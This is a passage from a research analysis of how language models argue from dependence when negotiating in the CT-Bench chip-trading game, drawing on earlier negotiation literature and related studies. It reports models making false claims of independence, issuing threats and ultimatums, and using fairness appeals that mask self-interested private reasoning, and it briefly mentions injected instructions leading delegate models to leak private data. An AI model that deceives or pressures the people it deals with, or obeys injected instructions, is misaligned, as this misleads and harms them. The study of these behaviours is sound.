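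P-Blue could have rejected the offer on that ground alone, but it also made a dependence argument. It stated that it was missing two red chips for its best route, but then claimed that it needed nothing from P-Red because it could avoid the red squares by taking a longer route. It concluded that "you need it more than I need your help", and demanded coverage of both red squares plus a green chip, or it would proceed alone.

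The board type rules this out. To classify the boards, Wyse and colleagues had a program list every route that visited no square twice and count the chips each player lacked for each one. On mutually dependent boards, both players were at least two chips short on every route. Even if a detour had existed, P-Blue's argument would have failed, because the next-shortest route takes eight steps and would have left P-Blue with eight chips and 60 points. A balanced exchange that let both players take six-step routes would have given it 70.

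P-Red's prompt included P-Blue's best route and chip requirements, but P-Red still replied that P-Blue's summary was correct and that "you don't strictly need my help to reach your goal". It offered two red chips and a green one for three blue ones. P-Red added that if P-Blue refused, both would go alone, although it had just said that it needed the blue chips to avoid being blocked.

P-Blue then found that the new offer placed one of the red chips at (3,3), the goal, which was green. P-Blue had made the same error in its previous message. It asked for the red chip at (3,1) instead, explaining that without it "I CANNOT reach my goal". A few lines later, it warned that it would "simply finish alone" if P-Red disagreed. P-Red accepted the correction and admitted that it could not reach its own goal without blue chips.

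| Claim on board 24 | Who made it | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| P-Blue can finish alone by a longer route | P-Blue; P-Red agreed | False: every route requires red chips that P-Blue lacks |
| P-Blue is missing two red chips | P-Blue | True |
| P-Blue needs one of them at (3,3) | P-Blue; P-Red repeated it | False: the goal is green, and P-Blue later named (3,1) |
| P-Red needs the deal more than P-Blue does | P-Blue | False: each needs two chips and scores zero without reaching the goal |
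| P-Red can go alone | P-Red | False: P-Red said the opposite when it accepted |

In the final contract, P-Blue promised three blue chips, at (0,1), (2,1) and (3,2), and P-Red promised two red chips, at (2,0) and (3,1), and a green chip at (3,3). P-Blue already had two green chips and needed only one, so P-Red's green chip saved it 5 points but did not make a new route possible. In return, P-Blue gave a third blue chip, although P-Red needed only two on its best route.

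If both players take the routes they discussed and the colours are as P-Blue finally described them, each spends three chips on its own steps and three on the other's, and finishes with ten chips and 70 points. After hearing P-Blue's false claim to be independent, P-Red had raised both its offer and its request from two chips to three, so P-Blue gained no visible advantage from the claim.

P-Blue's claim may have been a mistake rather than a bluff. In its first message, it listed colours for three squares on its route that it later changed, and it contradicted itself about whether it needed help. P-Red's agreement is as striking as the claim, because P-Blue had listed in the same message the two red chips it lacked.

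### Arguments in earlier negotiating programs

Computer scientists studied arguments between negotiating programs well before language models could write them. *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) surveys this work. In most earlier systems, programs could exchange only offers, acceptances and rejections. The survey defines an argument as information that may let an agent justify its own negotiating position or influence the other side's.

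Such information can save effort. In one of the survey's examples, a union rejects a pension plan because it wants shorter working hours. If the union only says no, management may waste time designing other pension plans. An explanation would direct management towards an offer the union could accept. The survey calls such an explanation a critique, and distinguishes it from a justification of one's own proposal and from a threat or promise that puts pressure on the listener. By these definitions, P-Red's opening sentence on board 53 was a justification. P-Blue's remark about the steep price was a critique, but it gave P-Red little help in finding a better deal for both.

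Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney explain more precisely how an argument can improve a deal. Their example is a car buyer who values safety at 18 and cheap parts at 12, and counts the price as a cost of 10. He believes Volvos are safe but have expensive parts, and Toyotas have cheap parts but aren't safe, so he values buying a Volvo at 8 and a Toyota at 2. If Toyotas are in fact as safe as Volvos, buying one is worth 20 to him, and a seller who convinces him of this makes him better off.

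A dependence argument between well-informed players has no comparable effect. On board 53, P-Red's chip was worth as much to P-Blue after the argument as before it, and the same 16 deals were possible. The argument could only change which of those deals P-Blue expected P-Red to accept. On board 24, a false belief could have prevented a good deal. If P-Blue really thought it could score 60 alone, it would reject any contract worth less than 60, even though it would score zero without P-Red's help.

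Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998) analyze pressure more closely in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*. They built a logical model of agents with beliefs, desires, goals and intentions, and a program that used it to negotiate. An argument succeeds in their model if it changes what the listener intends to do. Their running example has three self-interested robots on Mars, each looking for different minerals. One has a powerful camera, one has skilled fingers, and one is good at navigation. Each robot's expertise gives it bargaining power because the others may need its services.

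Kraus and colleagues formalized six types of argument that people commonly find persuasive:

- a threat;
- a promise of a future reward;
- an appeal to a past promise;
- a counterexample from the listener's own past behaviour;
- an appeal to prevailing practice, which points to others who did the same thing without harm;
- an appeal to self-interest, which tells the listener that the requested action serves one of its own goals.

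Although the robots' bargaining power comes from their need for each other, the list has no separate entry for arguing from dependence. Such an argument combines an appeal to self-interest with a threat. Kraus and colleagues distinguish the two with an example in which two agents want to do the same task, and one warns the other that insisting on it will delay the whole project. This is an appeal to self-interest because the speaker is only explaining a consequence, not threatening to cause it. "You need my red chips" also explains a consequence. But P-Red decides whether P-Blue gets a chip, so the same words become a threat to withhold help once P-Red asks for something in return.

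The two types work under different conditions. An appeal to self-interest is useful only if the listener has overlooked something, so the program doesn't use one against an agent it treats as able to infer everything that follows from what that agent knows. On board 53, P-Blue's prompt already described its need, so P-Red's reminder should have added nothing new. But language models don't infer everything that follows from their prompts, as P-Red's agreement on board 24 shows, so a reminder might influence a model even when its prompt already contains the facts.

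A threat works if the listener would rather comply than suffer the consequence and believes the speaker will carry out the threat. P-Blue met the first condition, because reaching the goal was worth much more to it than 20 points. It is less clear whether P-Blue should have believed that P-Red would withhold the chip. In the model of Kraus and colleagues, a listener considers how much the speaker would lose by carrying out the threat and how much the speaker cares about its reputation. P-Red would have gained 10 points from a transfer of 15, so it would have given up that gain by ending the talks over that offer. Each CT-Bench game was also a single encounter, so P-Red had no reputation to protect in later games.

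P-Blue never tested the threat. In the sixth turn, it could have repeated its offer of 15 points without saying it would accept 18. It might still have settled at 18, because P-Red could have made one more offer in the seventh turn. But P-Red would then have had to decide whether the extra 3 points were worth the risk of losing all 10.

The program of Kraus and colleagues also follows rules about when to use each argument. It starts with a plain request and turns to arguments only after a refusal. It then tries the available types from mildest to strongest, starting with appeals to prevailing practice and ending with threats. Threats have the strongest immediate effect, but carrying them out can hurt the speaker, and they lose their effect over time if the speaker doesn't follow through. On board 53, by contrast, P-Red argued from dependence in its first offer, before P-Blue had refused anything.

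In their labour example, a union asks for higher wages and management threatens layoffs. If the union cares more about jobs, it gives up the goal of a wage increase but may still want one. A party can thus yield to pressure without coming to believe that the terms are right. P-Blue's final message is compatible with this, since P-Blue confirmed the 18 points but did not call them fair.

### Replies to the argument

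A party facing a dependence argument can deny the facts, show that the dependence is mutual, deny that its need justifies the share demanded, point out what the speaker stands to gain, or cite its own alternatives. Some of these replies suit one board much better than another.

When a dependence argument relies on a false claim, the obvious reply is to deny that claim. On board 24, P-Red could have answered P-Blue by quoting P-Blue's own list of missing red chips. Neither transcript contains a correct denial. P-Blue's claim on board 24 falsely denied P-Red's opening statement that each needed the other. On board 53, the facts did not support P-Blue, and P-Red could easily have disproved a denial from its prompt.

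If both parties need the deal, the listener can accept that it needs help and add that the speaker does too. Premise 2 then fails, and premise 3 no longer favours either side. Haiku 4.5 replied this way on a mutually dependent board after its opponent proposed a contract of 5 points against 15. It told the opponent that the proposal "reveals you know the situation is symmetric", and called an earlier claim "intellectually dishonest". Wyse and colleagues quote the message as an example of guilt or social pressure. Haiku was right about the symmetry but had little basis for saying its opponent knew this, since a player that wrongly believed itself stronger might make the same offer.

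P-Red's opening on board 24 also described the need as mutual, as did GPT-4.1's proposal of 10 points each on another such board. Both players were justifying a first offer, not answering a dependence argument. When P-Blue claimed independence on board 24, P-Red did not repeat that the need was mutual, although that would have been a complete answer.

On an asymmetric board, the dependent player cannot claim equal need, but it can point out that the other player also loses something if the talks fail. On board 53, P-Blue could have offered 12 points and written that P-Red would finish with 77 instead of 70, and that no one else could give it those 7 points. Kraus and colleagues describe a similar appeal between two robots that plan to dig at the same site. One refuses to share the time because this would reduce its output, and the other replies that without sharing, both will end up with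 almost nothing. The appeal is weaker on board 53, where P-Red keeps its 70 points even without a deal. P-Blue did try it when it promised P-Red a reward, but it offered only 5 points, which would have left P-Red with no gain.

Neither transcript contains a clear rejection of premise 3. P-Blue could have admitted that it needed the chip and P-Red did not, and then asked why this should raise the price. It came closest when it complained about paying 20 points to a player that needed nothing, but it did not return to the point. A dependent player that rejects the premise must also choose its alternative rule carefully. An equal split of the gains would require a transfer of 40 points on board 53, however modest the rule sounds, so P-Red could cite it to support its demand for 20. Equal final scores would require a transfer of only 5, which a selfish P-Red has no reason to accept. P-Blue would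 have done better to offer the cost of the chip plus a fixed reward, such as 5 points for the chip and 5 more for the help.

The listener can reject premise 3 as a matter of fairness or of rational bargaining. Kraus and colleagues thought it made "no sense" to talk about fairness with a self-motivated agent, and reserved such appeals for agents with a common designer or organisation. On that view, P-Blue should have kept to arguments about P-Red's own score. But in CT-Bench, Haiku accused its opponent of unfairness and GPT-4.1 proposed a "fair contract", even though every player had been told to be selfish. A language model may respond to such appeals despite its instructions because, unlike the 1998 program, it doesn't evaluate requests by a fixed rule.

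Finally, the dependent party can mention what it could do without the agreement. On board 53, P-Blue could have said that it would wait until the talks ended and then try to get its red chip through ordinary trade, but it did not mention later trading. This reply would have been stronger in the version of the game with direct swaps than in the one with unenforced promises.

Of the alternatives mentioned in the two negotiations, only P-Red's on board 53 was real. The others, solo routes on board 24, did not exist. P-Blue took a considerable risk by claiming to have such a route. P-Red had said it would go its own way if they failed to agree, and if it had also refused all further dealings, both players would have scored zero.

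## How often models use the argument, and what they gain

The negotiations on boards 24 and 53 are two of 1,440, if each combination of six models, 80 boards and three contract types was run once. Wyse and colleagues used GPT-5-mini's labels to count how often each of the ten tactics appeared. Besides power exploitation and the tactics already described, the list includes making small step-by-step concessions. It also includes two tactics closer to bookkeeping than persuasion: checking the other player's squares and chips, and working out the cost of a route tile by tile.

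### How common the argument is

GPT-5-mini found power exploitation, meaning an argument from the other side's need, in 17.5% of the contract negotiations between copies of the two Llama models and in 54% of those between copies of the other four. The overall rate is about 42% if all six models count equally. Appeals to fairness were about as common, even though every prompt told the models to be selfish. They appeared in 74% of negotiations for Haiku 4.5 and 39% for the other models, or about 45% overall. Both differences between models are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each).

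An appeal to fairness can serve a selfish aim. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, used a classifier to compare the models' public messages with their private reasoning. The classifier flagged a public appeal to fairness alongside self-interested private reasoning in roughly 56% of the turns it classified. We therefore can't infer much from Haiku's 74% about how fair its terms were.

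The 54% rate suggests that models also used the dependence argument on boards where neither player had the stronger position. Only 40 of the 80 boards are asymmetric, so if the percentage covers all boards equally, using the argument in every negotiation on those 40 would account for only 50%. The other 4 points would have to come from independent and mutually dependent boards, and the real share from those boards is probably larger. P-Blue's false claim on board 24 is one example. Others may be claims that the speaker's help was worth more, or mistakes by GPT-5-mini. Wyse and colleagues chart the tactics by board type and by contract type but don't give those percentages in the text.

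They also don't explain why the Llama models used the argument so rarely. Perhaps these models followed the selfish instructions less closely. In the version of the game with direct swaps, both Llama models made many more "bad trades" (trades that brought no benefit to a player who could finish alone) than the other models did. Wyse and colleagues attribute this to overly pro-social behaviour. A model that gives away chips for nothing has little reason to argue about how much the other side needs them.

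All these rates depend on GPT-5-mini's labels, and Wyse and colleagues don't report comparing them with human labels. They did check the Qwen judge that decides whether a move falls under a natural-language contract, and found 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves. But deciding whether a contract covers a particular square is easier than deciding whether a message uses dependence to justify a demand.

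A human check of a model's labels can be small. For *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues ran 1,049 negotiations in which one model asked another for money. A third model recorded how much the holder of the money had promised. Two people labelled 300 of the holder's turns by hand. On 60 turns drawn at random, their agreement with the third model on whether the holder had promised anything was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

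Stricter definitions would also help, since Wyse and colleagues define each tactic in a single sentence. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) labels a message as a fairness appeal only if the speaker explicitly mentions fairness or a similar idea, uses it to support or evaluate a plan, and means more than politeness. "Sounds fair" doesn't count unless it justifies a concrete choice. Similar rules for power exploitation could settle borderline messages, such as an ultimatum that only hints at dependence. Labellers should also work without seeing the final terms, because an 18–0 contract might make an ambiguous message look more like exploitation.

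### What players secured in points contracts

Wyse and colleagues measure the terms of a points contract by net points, which are the points a player will receive if its partner reaches the goal minus the points the player promises to give if it reaches the goal itself. On board 53, P-Red secured 18 net points and P-Blue −18. In another negotiation, Haiku 4.5 moved from terms of 8 points against 15 to 9 against 14, then to 10 against 13. The total stayed at 23, while the difference between the two promises fell from 7 points to 3.

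On asymmetric boards, P-Red averaged 7.4 net points when it issued an ultimatum. Players who used deadline pressure averaged 1.3 net points on mutually dependent boards but typically had a net loss on asymmetric ones. Wyse and colleagues plot an average for each tactic but do not state the value for power exploitation in their text.

They call ultimatums "highly effective" for P-Red. To support this, we would need to know the average P-Red secured without an ultimatum, which the text doesn't give for all six models. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1, P-Red secured an average of 12.9 net points across its contracts on asymmetric boards, whatever tactics it used. That average and the 7.4 points P-Red secured with ultimatums cover different sets of models, so comparing them doesn't show whether ultimatums helped or hurt P-Red.

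Net points also exclude the 5 points that P-Red gives up for each chip it supplies. If both players take six-step routes and make no other trades, a P-Red with 7.4 net points gains 2.4 points overall when P-Blue needs one chip and loses 2.6 when it needs two. With an average of 12.9 net points, P-Red gains 2.9 points when P-Blue needs two chips and loses 2.1 when it needs three.

Finally, net points count promised points, which P-Red receives only if P-Blue reaches the goal. GPT-4.1 signed every points contract in the main version of the game, but on asymmetric boards it never brought both players above their solo scores. Across all boards, the two copies of GPT-4.1 together earned 73% of the maximum 140 points. They averaged 64 points each on mutually dependent boards. If they earned the full 140 on independent boards, their combined average on asymmetric boards must have been about 70,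 which is what P-Red can score alone. P-Blue therefore probably reached the goal in very few of these games, leaving P-Red with few of the promised points.

### Hiding the other player's state

The 12.9 points come from an experiment in which Wyse and colleagues varied what the players could see. In one condition, each copy of GPT-4.1 saw the other's position, goal, chips and best route while negotiating, and in the other, neither did.

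| Outcome | States visible | States hidden | Evidence for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Red's net points, asymmetric boards | 12.9 | 5.1 | p < 0.001 |
| P-Red's net tiles, asymmetric boards | 0.45 | 0.2 | p ≈ 0.15 |
| Even splits of points, mutually dependent boards | 70% | 75% | Not significant |
| Even splits of tiles, mutually dependent boards | 70% | 95% | Not significant |

Net tiles are the number of tiles P-Blue will cover for P-Red, minus the number P-Red will cover for P-Blue. Each tile is worth one chip, or 5 points, so even the visible average of 0.45 tiles is little more than 2 points.

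The result for net points is better evidence of cause and effect than the averages for tactics, because Wyse and colleagues changed what the players could see. They conclude that full information lets P-Red assess P-Blue's dependence and set its terms accordingly. But they hid both players' states at once, so P-Blue couldn't see P-Red's position either, and a P-Blue that doesn't know P-Red can finish alone has less reason to give way. Hiding only one player's state would show whose knowledge mattered. They say their software can already do this, but leave the experiment to future work.

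The experiment also doesn't show that the argument itself produced the extra 7.8 points. P-Red may have just made larger demands when it could see P-Blue's weakness, without arguing from it. The text doesn't include how often P-Red used power exploitation in each condition.

When the states were hidden, P-Red still secured 5.1 points, enough to cover one chip. It may have learned about P-Blue's need during the talks, since P-Blue readily admitted it on board 53. P-Red also had the advantage of going first.

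### The advantage of opening

In points contracts, P-Red got about 60% of the promised points even on independent and mutually dependent boards, where its only known advantage was that it opened the talks. On independent boards, both players can finish without help, so a points contract only moves points from one to the other. A selfish P-Blue should reject any contract that promises P-Red more than it returns, but copies of the same model often agreed to such terms. Tile contracts stayed close to an equal split, even on asymmetric boards.

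Other negotiation experiments have had similar results. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), GPT and Gemini models bargained over a camera, and the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did.

Better terms don't always mean a better final score, however. Wyse and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 play each other on mutually dependent boards, with each model opening in one set of games. With points contracts, GPT-4.1 averaged 68.6 points when it opened and 69.3 when it didn't, and Haiku averaged 58.2 and 62.4. Both models did slightly better as the second player, but 20 boards in each order are too few to draw firm conclusions from differences this small.

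An opening advantage can make a tactic look effective when it has no effect. If the players on a mutually dependent board promise 20 points in total and P-Red secures 60% of them, P-Red nets 4 points and P-Blue nets −4. If P-Red also makes two thirds of the deadline threats, the average for that tactic is about 1.3, the same as the reported figure. The paper's text doesn't specify which player used the tactic more often. On asymmetric boards, the average would be negative if most of the pressure came from P-Blue, because P-Blue tends to get worse terms whatever it says.

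### Other explanations for the averages

Differences between models could have a similar effect. If a model that uses many ultimatums also gives way easily when it plays P-Blue, ultimatums will often appear alongside good terms for P-Red in its self-play games. The two Qwen models, for example, signed contracts in which only one player would receive points on 74% of asymmetric boards, against 39% across all models. A fair comparison would therefore be between games with and without the tactic for the same model, player and type of board.

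The experiment by Sadab and colleagues suggests that the outcome can depend heavily on the listener's character. Each of their fifteen agents played against all the others, both as the asker and as the holder of the money. The holder's identity accounted for 47% of the variation in the amount given, and the asker's for 2%. Without the three holders that never lost and the two agents fine-tuned for persuasion, the figures were 22% and 4%. The setting differs from CT-Bench, because the holder could only lose money by agreeing and the asker was not allowed to make threats. But when both players are copies of one model, good terms for the speaker may reflect a compliant listener more than a strong argument.

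Concessions can also affect how often the tactic is used. Sadab and colleagues found that games in which the holder conceded lasted longer and therefore contained more explicit requests, so the concessions caused some of the link between requests and money. In CT-Bench, P-Red may issue an ultimatum when P-Blue hesitates but not need one when P-Blue gives in on the second turn, in which case the averages would understate the tactic's effect. They would overstate it if P-Red saves its ultimatum until P-Blue has already conceded most of the points.

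Averages over signed contracts also leave out the talks that failed. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026), more aggressive opening offers made an agreement less likely, but led to better terms for the player who made them when the two sides agreed. Counting only the signed contracts would therefore overstate the benefit of aggressive offers.

*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Among 279 agreements, prices were much better for buyers in Korean than in English. The study warns against concluding that Korean gets buyers better prices in general, because the language also changed which negotiations ended in agreement. In CT-Bench, the problem would affect some models more than others, because GPT-4.1 signed all its points contracts in the main version of the game, while Haiku signed only 80%.

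The small number of games also limits these results. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once with each type of contract. For GPT-4.1, Wyse and colleagues ran five games per combination and found that combined scores varied 2.2 times as much between boards as between repeated games on the same board. This supports their main results, but we can't tell from it whether a model would use the same tactics if it played the same board again. Their text also doesn't give the number of cases behind the averages of 7.4 and 1.3, or the uncertainty around them. With ten tactics, three types of board and two players, there are 60 such averages, so a few could look striking by chance.

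### An experiment to isolate the argument

To measure the effect of the argument, researchers could keep the board and the offer the same and change only the reason. They would write P-Red's opening message themselves, and a model would play P-Blue. On each asymmetric board, P-Blue would face three versions of the message in separate games:

- P-Red asks for 20 points, offers none and gives no reason.
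- P-Red makes the same offer and adds that P-Blue needs its red chips while it needs nothing from P-Blue.
- P-Red makes the same offer and adds a neutral sentence of similar length, such as a reminder of how the transfer works.

The third version is needed because attaching any explanation to a demand may make it work better. After the opening, P-Red would follow a fixed plan, such as lowering its demand by 2 points each time P-Blue refuses. Any consistent difference in the results would then come from P-Blue's response to the added sentence. The researchers would not need a classifier to find the argument, because they would have inserted it themselves.

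The best single measure would be P-Blue's first counteroffer, because later bargaining could obscure the argument's effect. The researchers should also record the final transfer, counting failed talks as zero, and each player's final score. They could repeat the test with an opening demand of 10 points to see whether the argument helps more when the demand is extreme. Running it on mutually dependent boards would show whether a false claim works as well as a true one.

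P-Blue should open half of the games, as in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), where the tested agent and its counterpart each open exactly half of the negotiations in every group of scenarios. When P-Blue opens, the scripted P-Red would make its demand in the second turn, again with or without the argument.

The number of games would be manageable. With 40 asymmetric boards, three messages and six models, one run of each combination takes 720 games, and Wyse and colleagues ran 1,600 with GPT-4.1 alone to check their results. If the difference in transfer between two versions of the message has a standard deviation of 6 points across pairs of games, about 70 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 2 points. For a single model, that means running each board at least twice with each message, and probably more, because repeated games on one board are not fully independent.

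In *Faithful Delegates?* (2026), Liu already used this kind of design to test other tactics. A model negotiated for a person in 252 situations, such as a refund dispute or a rental deposit. It faced each of seven tactics in every situation, and four of the tactics changed only the wording of the other side's messages, not its concessions. Liu counted a negotiation as a success if the model reached the right outcome and didn't breach its duties to the person, such as by revealing the lowest offer they would accept.

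Across 17 models, false claims of urgency left the success rate unchanged, and invented legal or policy limits changed it by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Starting with a very low offer and conceding slowly reduced it by 7 points. Planting an instruction in the message, such as an order to reveal private data, reduced it by 12 points.

Sadab and colleagues also changed only the appeal. The asker spoke for one named person in half of their games and for a group in crisis in the other half. The messages differed clearly, but the askers received 19.8% of the money when they spoke for one person and 22.0% when they spoke for a group. The researchers considered this difference small enough to treat the two as equivalent.

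These results suggest that the words of a dependence argument alone would have a small effect. But neither study tested a claim about who needs whom, and such a claim may also signal that the speaker will refuse to help. The argument might also affect the speaker. A model that has just written that it needs nothing from the other side may concede less in later turns, because its message remains in the conversation. A scripted P-Red would not show that effect, so the researchers could run a second set of games in which a model takes over as P-Red after the scripted opening.

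## Whether models use the bargaining power they hold

Using an advantage in bargaining can take three separate abilities: noticing that the other side is dependent, saying so, and turning that dependence into better terms. The second is not always necessary, since a player could notice its advantage and ask for more without mentioning it. On board 53, P-Red did all three and got a promise of 18 points. On board 24, P-Blue claimed an advantage it did not have.

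### People and hand-written programs

In their 2004 experiments with Colored Trails, Grosz and colleagues had groups of four students play on a 6 by 6 board. On one layout, every player needed a chip from another player. On another, one player could reach the goal alone, while each of the other three needed a chip that only this player could supply. Players could agree to exchange chips but did not have to send what they had promised, so standard game theory predicts that selfish players will exchange nothing.

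The researchers expected self-sufficient players to give chips less often and to ask for more in return. Self-sufficient students traded in both directions less often than students who needed help, and more often stayed out of trading. But they also more often gave chips away for nothing, which surprised the researchers. In the comparison with computer programs, 81% of the people in the self-sufficient role both gave and received chips, and only 11% did neither. These figures don't show the rate of exchange, so a student who demanded three chips for one counts the same as a student who swapped evenly. Some self-sufficient players may therefore have used their position to get more than they gave.

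Players were less generous when they could see each other's chips. More of them exchanged chips, and fewer gave chips away for nothing. Grosz and colleagues suggest that people who know each other's needs may be less willing to give freely.

Other students from the same university wrote programs to play the game. In the self-sufficient role, 81% of these programs neither gave nor received a chip, and none gave one away. A program that doesn't trade isn't exploiting its power, because it earns nothing from the other players' need. On the board with one self-sufficient player, an average of 1.1 out of four programs reached the goal, compared with 2.4 people in the same conditions. The programs averaged 70 points and the people 142.

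The researchers also wrote programs with fixed trading strategies. One type tried to get more chips than it gave in every exchange, unless it needed a chip for its next move. When four copies played on the board with one self-sufficient player, only one reached the goal, and they averaged 72.5 points. Programs that never gave away a chip averaged 71.6. A highly cooperative type proposed even swaps if it could finish alone. If it depended on others, it offered two chips for every chip it needed, although nobody had demanded that rate or used its dependence as an argument. All four copies of this type reached the goal, and they averaged 223 points.

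### Strong and weak sellers of the same house

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested whether language models bargain differently when their prompt describes them as strong or weak. Two copies of a model negotiated over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller could not accept less than $225,000 and the buyer could not pay more than $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. When the prompts gave neither side an advantage, the four small OpenAI models tested had median prices ranging from $225,000 to $228,500.

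They then wrote six scenarios in which one or both sides were strong or weak. A strong seller read that demand was high and that it had no need to hurry. A weak seller read that the economy was in recession and that it wanted to sell "come what may". A strong buyer was an investor with several other houses in view, and a weak buyer had young children and no other leads. Four of the scenarios changed the position of only one side:

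| Who was strong or weak | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

The figures are median prices in thousands of dollars, from the version in which the prompts also described the house and listed the prices of similar ones. If the models had used their positions, strong sellers would have got more than weak sellers, and strong buyers would have paid less than weak buyers. Only one of the eight comparisons goes the expected way (GPT-4.1-mini as buyer), five show no difference, and both of o4-mini's go the opposite way. o4-mini's weak sellers got $8,700 more than its strong ones. Without the details about the house, strong and weak sellers got the same median price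 with every model.

To study concessions, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b tanh(ax − c).

Here x is the turn, y is the offer, b is half the total change in the offers, and a determines how quickly they change. The researchers rescaled a and b and multiplied them to get a peak speed of concession. By this measure, the models generally conceded faster from a strong bargaining position than from a weak one. As a buyer, o4-mini conceded fastest when it had other houses to choose from. These estimates are shaky because the curve has four parameters and negotiations in the basic version averaged only five or six turns.

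The final prices are better evidence than the opening offers that the models made little use of their positions. Weak sellers also opened high, with the GPT-4.1 models starting around $235,000, and the researchers treat this as ignoring leverage. But a seller in a hurry has good reason to hide its urgency, and the weak seller's prompt still gave $240,000 as its preferred price.

Still, the models weren't necessarily wrong to ignore the story. Strong and weak sellers had the same minimum price, and neither lost anything by prolonging the talks. The prompts also described only the player's own situation, so a buyer didn't know it faced a desperate seller unless the seller told it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model acts on a description of its own strength, and is weaker evidence of whether it would press a counterpart it knew to be weak. Models seldom stated their advantage either.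 Without the house details, GPT-4o-mini used assertive strategies such as citing its alternatives at rates of only 0.3 to 0.7%, and some models invented alternatives that their prompts did not mention.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave models information the house buyers and sellers lacked. Two copies of Qwen-3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Each side's preferences varied at random from game to game. An informed player received a ranked list of what the other side valued, the advice "Their CRITICAL items = YOUR leverage", and an instruction to demand concessions in exchange. The model then only had to use this information to get better terms.

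The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored the deals on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the best possible deal for the side being scored.

| Who received the list | Buyer's average | Seller's average | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

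When only the seller knew what the other side wanted, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but the seller did not profit from the information.

The higher rate of failed talks makes the seller's result look worse. If these averages cover only signed deals, as they do in the study's second experiment, we can count each failure as zero. The seller's average then falls from about 0.39 without the list to 0.31 with it, and the buyer's hardly changes. The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. When only the seller had the list, the buyer again gained 0.070, and the seller lost 0.016.

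The models had understood the list. Before the first offer, one informed buyer noted in its private reasoning that the seller wanted a higher price, preferred sedans and liked annual service, but cared little about the trade-in value or the down payment, "so those are areas I can push on". By the middle of the talks, informed buyers scored above 0.7 for accuracy on the seller's five most important terms. Even uninformed players did better than chance, so they must have learned something from the conversation.

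To find out what went wrong afterwards, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same player's previous one. If a seller believed the buyer wanted a lower price and reduced it, for example, that counted as a concession. The researchers then checked whether the same offer also improved the terms that mattered most to the seller, as it would in a trade. On turns with a concession, this gain was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

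This measure would also miss cases where a player concedes in one turn and is rewarded in a later one, but the final deals show little sign of such rewards. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the model or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got about the same price (within $1,000) as those who did not. Among 123 deals for sedans, the final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

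The researchers then made both sides write a plan before every offer, naming a concession and a demand in return. Each plan was sensible on its own, but the plans did not fit together. In one case, a buyer offered a larger down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Among informed players, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they signed were no more efficient.

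The instructions may explain part of this softness. All players read that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal better than walking away was worth having. Walking away was worth the same as the worst possible contract, so almost every contract was better than no deal, and a seller that followed the prompt had little reason to hold out. Neither side had a better alternative elsewhere, so the experiment tested how models exploit the other side's wishes rather than an advantage from needing the deal less.

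In CT-Bench, by contrast, P-Red got better terms when the players could see each other's state. Its task was simpler, because it had one main number to raise, could finish alone and was told to be selfish. Finding profitable exchanges among ten terms over many turns seems much harder for these models than asking for more points from a player that is visibly stuck.

### Advantages that produce no deal

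If talks collapse, a negotiator gets only its outside option, however much bargaining power it had. Jiang and Akçakır, in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, ran role-plays in which negotiators had such an option (a BATNA), and found that models often failed without explicit instructions to cooperate. Without those instructions, their success rate was 50 to 80% lower than with them, and 50 to 60% lower than that of people in earlier studies. Giving the models an agreeable personality made only a marginal difference. These results suggest that the instructions strongly affect whether there are any gains to divide, but success rates don't show whether a model cited its BATNA or held out because of it.

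The same problem appears in CT-Bench when the players have no contracts. Both players beat their solo scores on only a fifth of asymmetric boards when they used direct swaps, and on none when they used non-binding promises.

A swap benefits P-Red immediately. With promises, P-Red has to rely on P-Blue to cover a later step, which helps only if P-Red's route crosses a blue square. P-Red may therefore have had little to gain even if it understood its position perfectly. The two rates also leave out the harshest outcome, in which P-Red accepts P-Blue's help and gives nothing back. P-Red can then finish above 70 while P-Blue stays stuck on zero, and the game does not count as one in which both players gained.

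The models that argued most from dependence were not the best at selling their help. Llama Maverick did far better than GPT-4.1 with direct swaps, although the Llama models seldom used power exploitation in the contract negotiations. The two sets of games had different rules, and six models are too few to establish a pattern.

### Skill and position

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models are not better negotiators, but they compared only four small ones. Studies with a wider range of models contradict this. Zhu and colleagues collected 167 human sessions at an elite business school for comparison, and report that the strongest models negotiate as well as MBA students. In other experiments, stronger models took a larger share from weaker ones.

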